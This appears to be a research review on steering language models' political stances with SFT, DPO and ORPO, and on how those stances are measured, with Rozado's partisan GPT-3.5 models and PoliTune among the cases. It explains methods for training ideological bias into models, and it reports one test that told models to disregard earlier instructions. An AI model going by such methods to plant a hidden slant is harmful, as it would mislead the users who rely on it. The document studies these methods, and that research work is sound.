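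Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supporting answers as preferred, DPO raised the probability of support for immigration by 0.53 in a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. When they swapped the labels, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. They attribute this to the influence of the reference model, which rarely opposed immigration.

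The worked example shows how that could happen. A margin of 5 was enough to overturn the rejected answer's initial lead of 4. If the lead had been 20, the same margin and loss would have left the rejected answer about three million times more likely than the preferred one. The same reduction in loss can therefore reverse the model's preference on one issue and produce no visible change on another, depending on how strongly the model favored the rejected answer at the start.

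### ORPO

*ORPO* (2024) combines SFT and preference training in one stage and needs no reference model. The name stands for odds ratio preference optimization, and the loss is

ORPO loss = SFT loss on y⁺ − λ × log σ(log[odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻)])

The odds of an answer are p / (1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The SFT loss, averaged per token, rises whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely, so ORPO would penalise an outcome in which both answers become less likely.

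ORPO also uses less memory because it needs no reference model. In tests of general instruction-following, a reward model consistently scored ORPO's answers higher than those from SFT and RLHF, and ORPO's win rate against DPO rose with model size. These tests did not cover politics, but one project has since used ORPO to train models of Swiss parties.

### Party models in a simulated coalition

To train its party models, *Digital Pantheon* took the 2019 election manifestos of the main parties in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, and split them into passages that each covered one theme. For every policy commitment in a passage, Gemma 3 27B wrote a question that a citizen might ask, a preferred answer that restated the commitment in the first person, and a rejected answer. The rejected answer either argued from an opposing ideology or avoided taking a position, so only some of the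 pairs contrast two ideologies.

The researchers also used Gemma 3 27B as the target model, in a compressed form that can run on consumer hardware. They trained a separate set of LoRA matrices for each party, with five passes of SFT over the preferred answers and then three passes of DPO over the pairs. They chose three passes to keep the model from losing its other abilities.

They argue that SFT alone would not have been enough. In their view, SFT only raises the likelihood of the target text, which adds a partisan style but leaves the model's default encyclopaedic neutrality intact, so the model would return to it under hostile questioning. DPO, by contrast, moves probability away from the neutral and opposing answers.

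The loss functions partly support the argument that SFT leaves a model's neutrality intact. The SFT loss has no term for a neutral answer, while DPO directly lowers the probability of a neutral answer if it is the rejected one. But "intact" is too strong, because a model that becomes much more likely to give partisan answers must become less likely to give other kinds, including neutral ones. Only testing can show how much of the neutrality survives SFT.

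The published tests cover the simulated negotiations. Models of N-VA, CD&V and Open Vld, the three parties that formed the real Flemish government in 2019, negotiated over 22 policy areas in four rounds. The researchers ran the simulation three times. The N-VA model also played the formateur, the politician who leads coalition talks and drafts the agreement. Another language model then traced each provision of the final agreement back to its source.

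It judged that 57.4% of the provisions came from a party's manifesto, either unchanged or in a weaker form, and 13.7% combined proposals from different parties. The other 28.9% had no basis in the manifestos. N-VA had the most influence in every run, averaging 40% of the traceable total. About 46% of the provisions matched the real coalition agreement at least partly, but only 9.9% matched it fully.

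These results don't separate the effects of SFT from those of DPO, because every party model went through both. The researchers list a comparison with and without each component as future work, and they report no test of an SFT-only model under hostile questioning. The survival of manifesto policies doesn't isolate the effect of SFT either, because the software retrieved relevant passages from the party's manifesto and added them to the prompt at each turn. Even a model without this training might have defended those policies.

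The most relevant evidence is an observation from early trials that an untuned Gemma acting as formateur favoured the moderate parties, even when its prompt stated each party's voting power. A party-tuned formateur gave the parties influence in line with their power. This suggests that the training as a whole had an effect that the prompt did not, but it does not show which stage of training was responsible.

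### Comparing the training methods

A fair comparison of training methods would apply each one to a copy of the same model, using the same questions and answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They selected 200 Pew survey questions on which the most common Democratic and Republican answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They used paraphrases of 100 questions for training and kept the other 100 for testing. They also varied the proportion of examples that favoured the Democratic answer, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

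The models were base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Steering with SFT used the favoured party's answer as the target, while steering with DPO used it as the preferred answer and the other party's as the rejected one. DPO always followed a round of SFT, because base models could not yet answer in the required format. In the main experiment, that first round used equal numbers of Democratic and Republican answers, so any slant came almost entirely from the DPO stage.

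SFT and DPO exaggerated the slant of the data by similar amounts. On questions covered in training, the models sided with the majority party more often than the data did, by an average of 14 to 17 percentage points after SFT and 16 to 18 after DPO. The average could not have exceeded 25 points, because the models had limited room to move further. A model trained on 90% Democratic answers, for example, could gain only ten points. The exaggeration largely disappeared when the researchers trained the models to write out their reasoning before choosing an answer.

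Although the figures are similar, the two methods train models to different levels of confidence. If 70% of the examples for a question favour the Democratic answer, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 70%. A test that records only the most likely answer will then count the model as Democratic every time. On the same mixture, DPO with a beta of 0.1 reaches its lowest loss at a margin of 8.5, which multiplies the odds of the Democratic answer by nearly 5,000.

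Liu and colleagues' measurements fit this account. On a confidence scale from 0 to 1, models trained on evenly mixed data scored below 0.25 after SFT but about 0.7 after DPO. When the researchers scored the full set of probabilities instead of only the top answer, the exaggeration shrank most for SFT. An SFT model trained on mixed data may therefore give left-wing and right-wing answers on different attempts, whereas a DPO model is more likely to give answers from the same side each time.

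Liu and colleagues also tested how well each method removes a model's existing stance. They used SFT to make eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought every version back to the middle. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing examples.

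SFT replaced the old stance and DPO preserved it, which is the opposite of what *Digital Pantheon* would suggest. However, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO, and that could explain much of the difference. The models were also choosing numbered options rather than writing prose, and SFT had only just taught them the stance it replaced. A chatbot's neutrality, which comes from much longer training, may be harder to remove.

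The size of the effect also depends on the preference-training method. Bhatia and colleagues compared DPO with PPO and SimPO, using their supporting and opposing answers. PPO, the reinforcement-learning method commonly used in RLHF, changed the small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.02 or less, whichever side they marked as preferred. This is probably because PPO explicitly penalizes departures from the reference model. SimPO has no reference model and stops increasing the preferred answer's lead once it reaches a fixed amount. It raised support by 0.15, while DPO raised it by 0.53. The comparison did not include SFT on the same answers.

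They also report that a larger beta kept the model closer to its starting stance with PPO, as the theory predicts, but let it move further with DPO. Beta also multiplies the size of every DPO update, so a larger value may speed up the change in a short run, even though it would hold the model back over a long one. A trainer can't assume that lowering beta will produce a stronger stance.

### Training and prompting

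No study described here compares SFT, DPO and prompting on written political answers while holding the content fixed. *PoliTune* used SFT on real social media posts and DPO on generated answers, so its DPO models may have written better because of the data rather than the method. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned small models to represent a range of ideologies and found that adding an explicit prompt improved them only marginally. This result doesn't show how well prompting would work without fine-tuning.

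*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, SFT and DPO, but on emotions and personality. When Llama 3.1 8B had to express a given emotion in open-ended text, the best prompt with examples succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 74% for SFT and 58% for DPO. These figures do not reliably rank the methods, because the SFT and DPO models were trained on different datasets, and SFT ran for 2,048 steps while DPO ran for 128. An emotion is also easier to convey in a few examples than a party's position on dozens of issues.

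Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a prompt conflicts with a trained stance by telling their models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Among models trained in two stages, the prompt reversed 58% of answers when the model was neutral after both stages, 14% when it leaned Democratic after both, and 2% when it leaned Republican after both. A model's stance after the first stage predicted its resistance to the prompt better than the training method used in the second stage did.

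Preference training does not generally make models ignore instructions. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) found that prompts could steer ordinary Llama-based models towards a requested stance 81% of the time after SFT, 88% after DPO and 90% after RLHF. Those models had learned to follow instructions of all kinds, so resistance to steering seems to come from one-sided data.

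In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tracked this resistance as it developed. They trained models on one side of everyday value dilemmas, such as individual choice against loyalty to the group. Under SFT, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also stopped answering from the other side when prompted to. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1 had the same two effects, as did a smaller SFT experiment with Pew survey questions.

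So SFT alone can do much more than add a partisan style, at least when the model chooses between two options. In free text, models kept the ability to give the other side's position for longer, and some could still argue for that side's option after they no longer picked it.

In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which answer belonged to the other side. Dierking and colleagues therefore gave the most heavily trained Llama models a short round of SFT on that task. The models went from almost never following instructions for both sides to doing so on more than 90% of new questions, and they largely kept their trained stance when the prompt named no side. The similar wording of the two tasks may explain some of the recovery, but the recovery suggests that one-sided training had left the opposing answers in the models and made them hard to elicit.

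## How is a model's political stance measured, and what counts as consistent?

Some of Dierking and colleagues' models could still argue for an option they no longer picked, so a multiple-choice test and a writing task would have given different results for the same training. Any measure of how far a model's stance has shifted therefore depends on what researchers ask, what form of answer they allow, and how they score the answers.

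### Questionnaires, surveys and open answers

The best-known instrument is the Political Compass Test. It has 62 propositions on six subjects, ranging from the economy to religion and sex (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*). A typical one is "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give an economic score and a social score, each between −10 and +10.

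The test's owners keep the scoring weights secret, but Debevc and colleagues recovered them by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website and fitting a linear formula to the resulting scores. In their reconstruction, 18 propositions count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score, and one towards neither. Going from one extreme answer to the other moves the score by an average of 1.11 points on an economic proposition and 0.47 on a social one, so a few changed answers can noticeably shift a model's economic position. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", lands 4.36 points from the centre of the social axis, even though its answers don't depend on the content.

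Survey questions are useful because real people have answered them. OpinionQA, a widely used dataset, takes its questions from the same Pew survey panel that supplied the starting questions for IdeoINST. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* uses 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American voters, and places models and voters on one scale. Every model fell on the Democratic side. When the same researchers had models vote on bills from Congress, the models were spread across the gap between the two parties, so how partisan a model looks depends partly on the people it is compared with.

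Voting advice applications compare a user's views with those of parties or candidates. Barmettler used the Swiss application Smartvote, which asks, for example, whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. It codes "yes" as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. Agreement on a question is 100 × (1 − d² / 100²), where d is the difference between the two answers, and these scores are averaged over the questions and over a party's members. A model that answers "yes" agrees 93.75% with a politician who answers "rather yes" and 0% with one who answers "no". This method places a model relative to actual parties without requiring a definition of the centre, but it only makes sense within one country's politics.

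In the remaining method, the model writes freely and a person or an LLM judge labels each answer as left, right or neutral. This is closest to how people use chatbots, and it suits models trained on contrasting pairs because their training data are also written answers.

### The bias score and what it hides

The usual summary of labelled answers is the bias score:

bias score = (right-leaning answers − left-leaning answers) / all answers

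The stance score is the number of right-leaning answers minus the number of left-leaning answers, divided by the total number of answers. It ranges from −1 if every answer leans left to +1 if every answer leans right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and 60 answers lean left, 30 are neutral and 10 lean right. Its score is (10 − 60) / 100 = −0.5. If the same model gives 10 left-leaning, 20 neutral and 70 right-leaning answers after training on right-wing answers, its score becomes (70 − 10) / 100 = +0.6, a shift of 1.1. On this scale, a model that starts at −0.5 can move three times as far right as left.

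Two models can also reach the same score in different ways. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports the percentage of liberal answers minus the percentage of conservative ones, which is the bias score with its sign reversed. ChatGPT's original answers to real users' political questions, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were 81% neutral, 13% liberal and 6% conservative, for a bias score of −0.06. Grok 4.1 Fast scored −0.07 on the same questions, closer to zero than the other four newer models, but its answers were 66% neutral, 20% liberal and 13% conservative. Grok took sides more often than ChatGPT had, but its liberal and conservative answers partly cancelled out in the score.

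Averaging over topics causes the same problem. One model might score +0.5 on each of six topics, and another might score +1 on three topics and 0 on the other three. Both have a mean of +0.5, but the first leans right on every topic, while the second gives only right-wing answers on three topics and has no net lean on the rest. The standard deviation, which measures spread around the mean, is 0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. A study that reports only the mean can't show whether training has produced a general ideology or strong leanings on a few topics.

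### Four kinds of consistency

A model's stance can be consistent across topics, wordings, languages or answer formats. Consistency across one of these is weak evidence of consistency across the others.

Topics matter most when someone claims that training has made a model "conservative" or "progressive". *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* rescales each issue so that the average strong Democrat scores 0 and the average strong Republican scores 1. Mistral Large scores −0.46 on immigration, well to the left of strong Democrats, and 0.84 on policing, close to strong Republicans. Many voters hold similar mixtures of views, so this isn't a malfunction, but no single number can describe it.

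*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) uses "topic consistency" in a narrower sense. It compares a model's answers to related questions within one topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. The measure is the average distance of the model's answer probabilities from their common centre. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and about 0.46 when a model reverses its answer completely between two options. Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19 on controversial American topics, while human participants averaged 0.29. The model was far less consistent on euthanasia (about 0.4) than on women's rights (0). Because the measure only compares answers within a topic, a model could score 0 on every topic and still lean left on guns and right on immigration.

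Debevc and colleagues also look at individual answers rather than the average, counting the share that point in the same political direction, where 50% is chance. For Gemma 3 27B, 71% of economic answers pointed left. When the researchers told the model to answer as a centrist, that share fell only to 64%, but the share of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" answers fell from 61% to 21%. The instruction mainly made the answers milder rather than changing their direction, but this would appear in a compass score as a move to the centre.

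Small changes in wording can shift a model's measured stance. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, two models from 2023, for their opinion on each compass proposition in ten nearly identical ways. When they asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, its economic score went from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. The gaps between wordings were larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself across wordings on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under every wording, so only the strength of their lean changed.

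Later work on more models suggests that wording matters less. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compares answers to its standard voter prompt with answers to reworded versions. Across 33 models, agreement averaged about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper calls the positions "essentially invariant" to the wording, which is generous for a kappa of 0.7. Barmettler cites a study in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and phrasing explained under 2%. Rewording seems to change a model's exact position more than its position relative to other models.

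The practical answer is to average over many wordings, as Debevc and colleagues did with 300 variations. They also reversed the order of the options and of their labels, so that any bias toward the first option or the letter A cancels out. Their results show that recording only a model's most likely answer, a common practice, makes the model look steadier than it is. This removes the randomness from repeated runs, but the uncertainty reappears as greater sensitivity to the prompt.

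The language of a question affects some models' answers much more than others'. Barmettler asked models to vote on Swiss referenda in German, French, Italian and Romansh, using the government's translations. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the votes, Llama 4 Maverick on 58% and Mistral Large on 50%. Mistral voted Yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. The differences did not follow the divide between German-speaking and French-speaking voters, so the models were probably not imitating local opinion. In the compass tests by Debevc and colleagues, changing the language typically moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, which is enough to matter for a model near the centre but too little to make a model playing a left-wing libertarian look like a right-wing authoritarian.

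### Forced choices and free answers

The main objection to questionnaires concerns the last kind of consistency, across answer formats. When Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the compass propositions without insisting on a choice, four of the ten, including three versions of GPT, never picked one of the four options, and even the most compliant model failed to do so about a quarter of the time. In 95 of the 100 invalid answers the researchers read, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Most earlier studies had added an instruction such as "you have to pick one", so they recorded a position that the model would not otherwise have taken. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) makes the same objection to opinion surveys in general, because a chatbot that would refuse to give a real user its opinion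 has to pick an answer, which researchers then count as a preference.

Röttger's team then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write opinion pieces, blog posts and similar texts that took a clear stance on each proposition. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in multiple-choice form and mostly disagreed in prose, while no proposition showed the reverse. This is consistent with the multiple-choice format encouraging agreement, a bias well known from human surveys. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collects open answers alongside a five-point scale partly for that reason. About two-thirds of the changes in stance between the two formats that affected the economic score moved the model to the right.

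These models are old, and Moore and colleagues found smaller differences between formats in larger models, but the objection also applies to newer ones. Debevc and colleagues found that letting Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 write an answer before choosing an option systematically changed their compass scores.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* defends the Political Compass on the grounds that its results are easy to compare across studies, and cites earlier evidence that models lean the same way on many different questionnaires. These are fair reasons to use it to detect a general lean, but weaker reasons to use it to predict behaviour, because all those questionnaires share the forced format and the lean they show did not carry over to the votes on Swiss referenda. For a model trained on contrasting pairs, a compass score is best used to supplement written answers on the issues in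 question.

A neutral option does not fully solve the problem. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, point out that people choose a middle category for several reasons, including to avoid answering, so it does not reliably indicate a moderate view. They measure avoidance separately by first estimating how likely a model is to decline each of 105 test prompts, then placing only the remaining answers on a left–right scale. Both steps use item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives more weight to the questions that best separate respondents. To calibrate the scale, they fine-tuned liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. They conclude that the untuned models mostly avoided taking positions, and that tests which force an answer overstate the models' bias.

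### Are models as inconsistent as voters?

Political scientists have long known that most voters combine liberal and conservative opinions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* measures this mix by coding each of the 46 survey answers as +1 if conservative and −1 if liberal, then taking the variance of each person's answers. The variance is 0 if all the answers fall on one side and 1 if they split evenly. A person with 25% conservative answers has a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 0.75.

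The median voter scored 0.79 and strong partisans averaged 0.61. The models that companies actually release averaged 0.60, so they were about as one-sided as strong partisans. (The paper's introduction likens most models to the median voter, but these figures contradict it.) The researchers also compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions:

| Model | Variance of the base model | Variance after instruction tuning |
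|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Before tuning, Llama resembled the median voter, while Falcon and Qwen were even more mixed. After tuning, all three were close to strong partisans. The paper suggests that tuning makes a model's politics more coherent as well as more left-wing.

Variance can't separate consistency from political lean. When every answer is +1 or −1, the variance is exactly 1 minus the square of the mean, so any model that moves from an even split towards one side must become more "consistent". The drop in variance and the shift to the left are therefore largely the same finding. Variance also can't distinguish a respondent with firm but mixed views from one who answers at random. The three base models gave the same answer at least 85% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the options, which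 makes pure guessing unlikely. However, the comparison covers only three model families, and the paper labels it exploratory.

Moore and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their base models were more consistent than the tuned ones. The results probably conflict because the studies measure consistency differently. A base model that gives "yes" and "no" almost equal probability on every question is perfectly consistent by Moore and colleagues' measure, because its probabilities never change. But if a researcher records only the more likely answer each time, the answers may fall on both sides, with a variance near 1.

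Consistency also depends on the material. Variance here measures how often a model switched between siding with the Republican and the Democratic majority. The models' median variance was 0.66 on bills before Congress and 0.99, almost an even split, on Supreme Court cases. The political direction of a court case is often hard to see from its description, so a model with a strong lean on survey questions may be unable to apply that lean to court cases.

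### Scores that move for no political reason

Scores on a test used to measure the effect of political training should not change when a model is trained on text unrelated to politics. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) checked this in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, using four models of four to eight billion parameters. For each of four tasks, such as summarising or answering questions, they fine-tuned every model once on political text and once on neutral text, collecting 2,693 test results in total.

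Neutral text moved the scores about as often as political text did. Across four models, four tasks and two axes, neutral data produced a statistically significant shift in 26 of 32 cases and political data in 24. People do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulas, so the researchers doubt that the test measures anything like a political view in a model.

The result is weaker than it first looks because it counts significant shifts but ignores their size and direction. The researchers also chose the political data for its subject matter, not its slant, so there was no reason to expect a shift in a particular direction. Still, if a model's compass score changes after training on right-wing answers, that alone is poor evidence that the right-wing content caused the change. A researcher can fix this by training one copy of the model on the left-wing answers, another on the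 right-wing answers and a third on neutral text of the same length. Side effects of fine-tuning should appear in all three copies, while a political effect should make the first two copies' scores diverge.

### Can one language model judge another?

Open-ended answers avoid the forced choice but have to be labeled, and when there are thousands of them, the labeler is nearly always an LLM. Wachter and colleagues object that researchers often use LLM judges without validating them, and that a judge's own hidden bias may affect the results. This concern is greater for contrasting pairs, because the same model may write the training answers and grade the outcome, as GPT-4 did for IdeoINST.

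A judge that shares the generator's lean would tend to label mildly left-wing answers as neutral. If it did this to half of all left-leaning answers, the score in the worked example would be −0.2 instead of −0.5 before training, and +0.65 instead of +0.6 afterwards. The measured shift would be 0.85, when the true shift was 1.1. Comparing scores from before and after training therefore doesn't cancel the judge's bias, because training changes the number of left-leaning answers that the judge could mislabel.

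None of the studies discussed here directly tests whether judges share a generator's lean. The nearest evidence is the balanced control answer that Khetan and Khetan's judges placed left of centre. The evidence that judges disagree with one another is stronger. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* uses majority labels from a panel of three judges, whose pairwise agreement averaged only 0.38 on Cohen's kappa. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of how models treat countries in international conflicts, reports that its two judges supported the same overall findings but scored individual cases differently. Averages over hundreds of answers are therefore more trustworthy than any single label.

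A panel removes errors that only one judge makes, but not those that all the judges share. The three judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. According to the paper, none of these laboratories had a model under test, but all three did.

Human labels are a better check, provided they cover the same task. Röttger and colleagues had two people label 200 written answers as agreeing with a proposition, disagreeing or doing neither, and GPT-4 matched the agreed labels on all but one. This test was easy, because judging whether an answer agrees with a given sentence is much simpler than judging whether it leans left, and because labelling every answer "disagree" would have scored 79%.

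Debevc and colleagues avoid the need for a judge model by calculating the expected compass score directly from the probabilities that a model gives to the four answer options. But this requires the model to choose among fixed options, which brings back the problems of forced choice. Wachter's team lets the model answer freely, but needs another language model to classify the answers as agreement or refusal before the statistical analysis. A study can address both weaknesses by scoring fixed options without a judge, having people label a sample of the written answers, and checking whether the two methods show a shift in the same direction.

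## How far do models trained on many issues move?

Training a model on a broad mix of political questions usually moves it in the intended direction. How far it moves is harder to determine, because the main studies used different tests and published many of their results only as plots.

Most of the evidence comes from four studies. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) made left-wing, right-wing and moderate versions of GPT-3.5. *PoliTune* used its social media data to move two small open models left or right. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues, 2024) trained a Llama model to speak for any of the main Swiss parties. *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025), the published version of *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, trained models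 for five positions on the American political spectrum.

| Study | Target models | Training data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34,434 passages (left), 31,848 (right), 14,293 (moderate) | SFT |
| *PoliTune* | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | 9,000–11,000 posts or 2,300–2,800 pairs per side | SFT or DPO |
| Stammbach and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 92,986 comments by candidates | ORPO or SFT |
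| Paschalides and colleagues | Phi-2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | 2,093–6,843 questions with answers per position, plus other tasks | SFT |

### Three versions of GPT-3.5

Rozado trained LeftWingGPT on articles from magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, and on excerpts from books by left-leaning writers such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz. RightWingGPT's training data came from *National Review*, *The American Conservative* and writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell. For DepolarizingGPT, Rozado used material from the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank that tries to reconcile left and right. All three datasets also included answers to political questions generated by GPT-3.5 itself. Rozado trained each model for two passes over its data, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

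Only the generated answers resemble one side of a contrasting pair, and Rozado does not report what share of the training text was synthetic. So the experiment shows that a mixture of partisan text can move a model, but not how much the generated answers contributed.

The three models took 11 political tests. RightWingGPT scored on the right, LeftWingGPT on the left, and DepolarizingGPT closer to the centre. Rozado plots their positions on charts but gives no coordinates. For comparison, 24 ordinary chatbots averaged −3.69 on the economic axis of the Political Compass and −4.19 on the social axis. A right-wing version of a typical chatbot would have to move about four points on each axis just to reach the centre.

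That starting lean may be partly an artefact of the test. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), which classified 88,110 responses from 11 models, concludes that the Political Compass exaggerates the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5. The scoring is also a problem, because GPT-3.5 wrote some of the training answers, served as the target model, and then matched each test answer to one of the permitted options. Rozado checked 119 of these matches by hand and agreed with 93%, but those answers came from the ordinary chatbots, not the partisan models.

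A later study, Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), gives better evidence because it also covers free text. It compared LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT with 20 chatbots and six base models. The models wrote policy recommendations on 27 topics and commented on 290 public figures. Another model judged the politics of the recommendations and the tone of the comments. Rozado also counted phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, and gave the models three political tests. On the four measures combined, the two partisan models were further from the centre than any other model.

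LeftWingGPT used many more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, while RightWingGPT used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones. Rozado suggests that Democratic phrases, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English. The imbalance may also reflect where the models started. All the ordinary chatbots sounded more like Democrats, so RightWingGPT may have moved a long way to end up only slightly on the Republican side.

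### PoliTune's scores and paths

*PoliTune* trained its models with LoRA at rank 16, which lets the added matrices change each weight matrix in only 16 independent directions. It used batches of 64, so a full pass over the 2,800 right-leaning pairs took only 44 updates.

The models answered the same prompts throughout training to show how their stance changed. GPT-4 scored each answer from 0 (strongly left-leaning) to 20 (strongly right-leaning), with 10 as neutral. Llama 3's scores approached 20 after training on right-leaning data and fell towards 0 after training on left-leaning pairs. Mistral also moved right after DPO on the right-leaning pairs.

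These scores cover few political topics. The printed list contains five prompts, but two are identical, which may be a mistake, since no prompt is about the Democratic Party. The four distinct prompts are about the model's opinions of the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and about its own ideology. A model could score close to 20 by praising Trump and calling itself a conservative, regardless of its answers on taxes or immigration.

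The researchers also gave the models the Political Compass Test at intervals during training and plotted the results as paths. Llama 3 moved right with right-leaning training and left with left-leaning training, under both SFT and DPO. Training on text that the researchers had not turned into instructions and replies was much less effective.

The compass paths call for some caution because Kamal and colleagues found that training on neutral text can also shift compass scores. They tested close relatives of both *PoliTune* models, and their Mistral model shifted significantly on both axes after training on each of four neutral datasets. Such side effects can't easily explain *PoliTune*'s results for Llama 3, because that model moved in opposite directions depending on the data. For Mistral, the conference paper plots only the rightward path, so side effects could account for part of the movement.

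The sample answers raise a further doubt, because one model seems to have learned progressive vocabulary better than progressive economics. Three of the answers compare Llama 3 after SFT on real posts with Llama 3 after DPO on generated pairs, both apparently trained towards the left. Both versions agree that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, a priority usually associated with the right, but the DPO version justifies its agreement with concern for people hurt by "decades of stagnant wages" and a wish for "a more equitable economy for everyone".

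The DPO answers are better written, but on the death penalty both versions take the same side, and the DPO version argues for it at greater length. *PoliTune* doesn't break its scores down by topic, so it is unclear whether the models moved on every issue or mainly on the parties and politicians named in the prompts.

### One model for every Swiss party

Stammbach and colleagues wanted a model that could state any party's view accurately, so they trained a single model and named the party in the prompt. Their data came from Smartvote, the Swiss voting advice application, where candidates for parliament can add comments to their yes-or-no answers. In each training pair, the preferred answer was a comment by a candidate from the named party, and the rejected answer was a comment on the same question, in the same language, by a candidate from another party. Candidates from different parties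 sometimes agree, so the two comments in a pair may express the same view.

The researchers tested the model on questions from the 2023 election that were absent from its training data. One was whether the state should do more to promote equal educational opportunities. ChatGPT, prompted to answer as a member of each party, gave nearly the same "yes" for all of them, including the right-wing SVP. The model trained with ORPO gave different answers: for the SVP, that promoting low-achieving pupils "is not the solution", and for the centre-right FDP, that schools are a matter for the cantons.

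To measure how much two parties' answers differed, the researchers divided the number of words the answers shared by the number of distinct words across both. The result for the ORPO model was 0.24, roughly half the figure for ChatGPT. They also used MAUVE, a score that is higher when generated text is more like real text. The ORPO model scored 0.64, and SFT on the same comments scored 0.38. GPT-3.5 scored 0.49 with examples in its prompt, and GPT-4o scored 0.16 without them.

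Both measures depend partly on style. Candidates write short, blunt comments, and a model trained on thousands of them will write that way too, while ChatGPT tends to write polite paragraphs. A higher MAUVE score therefore doesn't show that the model states the party's position correctly.

Human judgement is a better test of accuracy, and the ORPO model's advantage was smaller on that test. A Swiss annotator with a degree in political science compared pairs of answers from four models, and preferred the ORPO model's in about 60% of cases. The researchers also examined the 68 comparisons that involved this model and had a clear winner. The model won 60% of the 35 that were decided on accuracy, 44% of the 27 decided on nuance, and half of the other six. That is about 36 wins in total, or 53%, which is hardly better than chance. The overall figure of 60% may be higher because it treats ties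 differently.

ORPO's lead over SFT on the automatic measures is still useful evidence because both methods used the same comments. The researchers also tried DPO and RLHF but dropped both because the models' output was so poor. They had not tuned the settings, and they expect other preference methods could work as well as ORPO. *Digital Pantheon*, which later trained party models with SFT followed by DPO, supports that expectation.

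### Five positions instead of two

Paschalides and colleagues tried to teach finer distinctions between five positions: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right. Neighbouring positions differ partly in pace and firmness. For example, the progressive left would "ban fossil fuels immediately", while the left wing favours a transition over a decade.

They started with statements by 447 American politicians and placed each politician on the political spectrum based on bills sponsored or co-sponsored in Congress. GPT-4o turned the statements into first-person opinions and wrote a neutral question for each. The models also learned to fill gaps in party manifestos, identify the subjects of bills, and rank statements by how well they fit an ideology. The first round of training produced broad left-wing, right-wing and centrist models, and a second round made the left-wing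 and right-wing models more specific.

The researchers compared these models with base models that had not received this training but whose prompt named the desired position. They also tested the trained models with and without the position named in the prompt. Even when it was not named, the instructions told the model that it had "a strong and unwavering political ideology". The results therefore show how a trained model responds when told it has a strong ideology, and may not apply to ordinary conversation.

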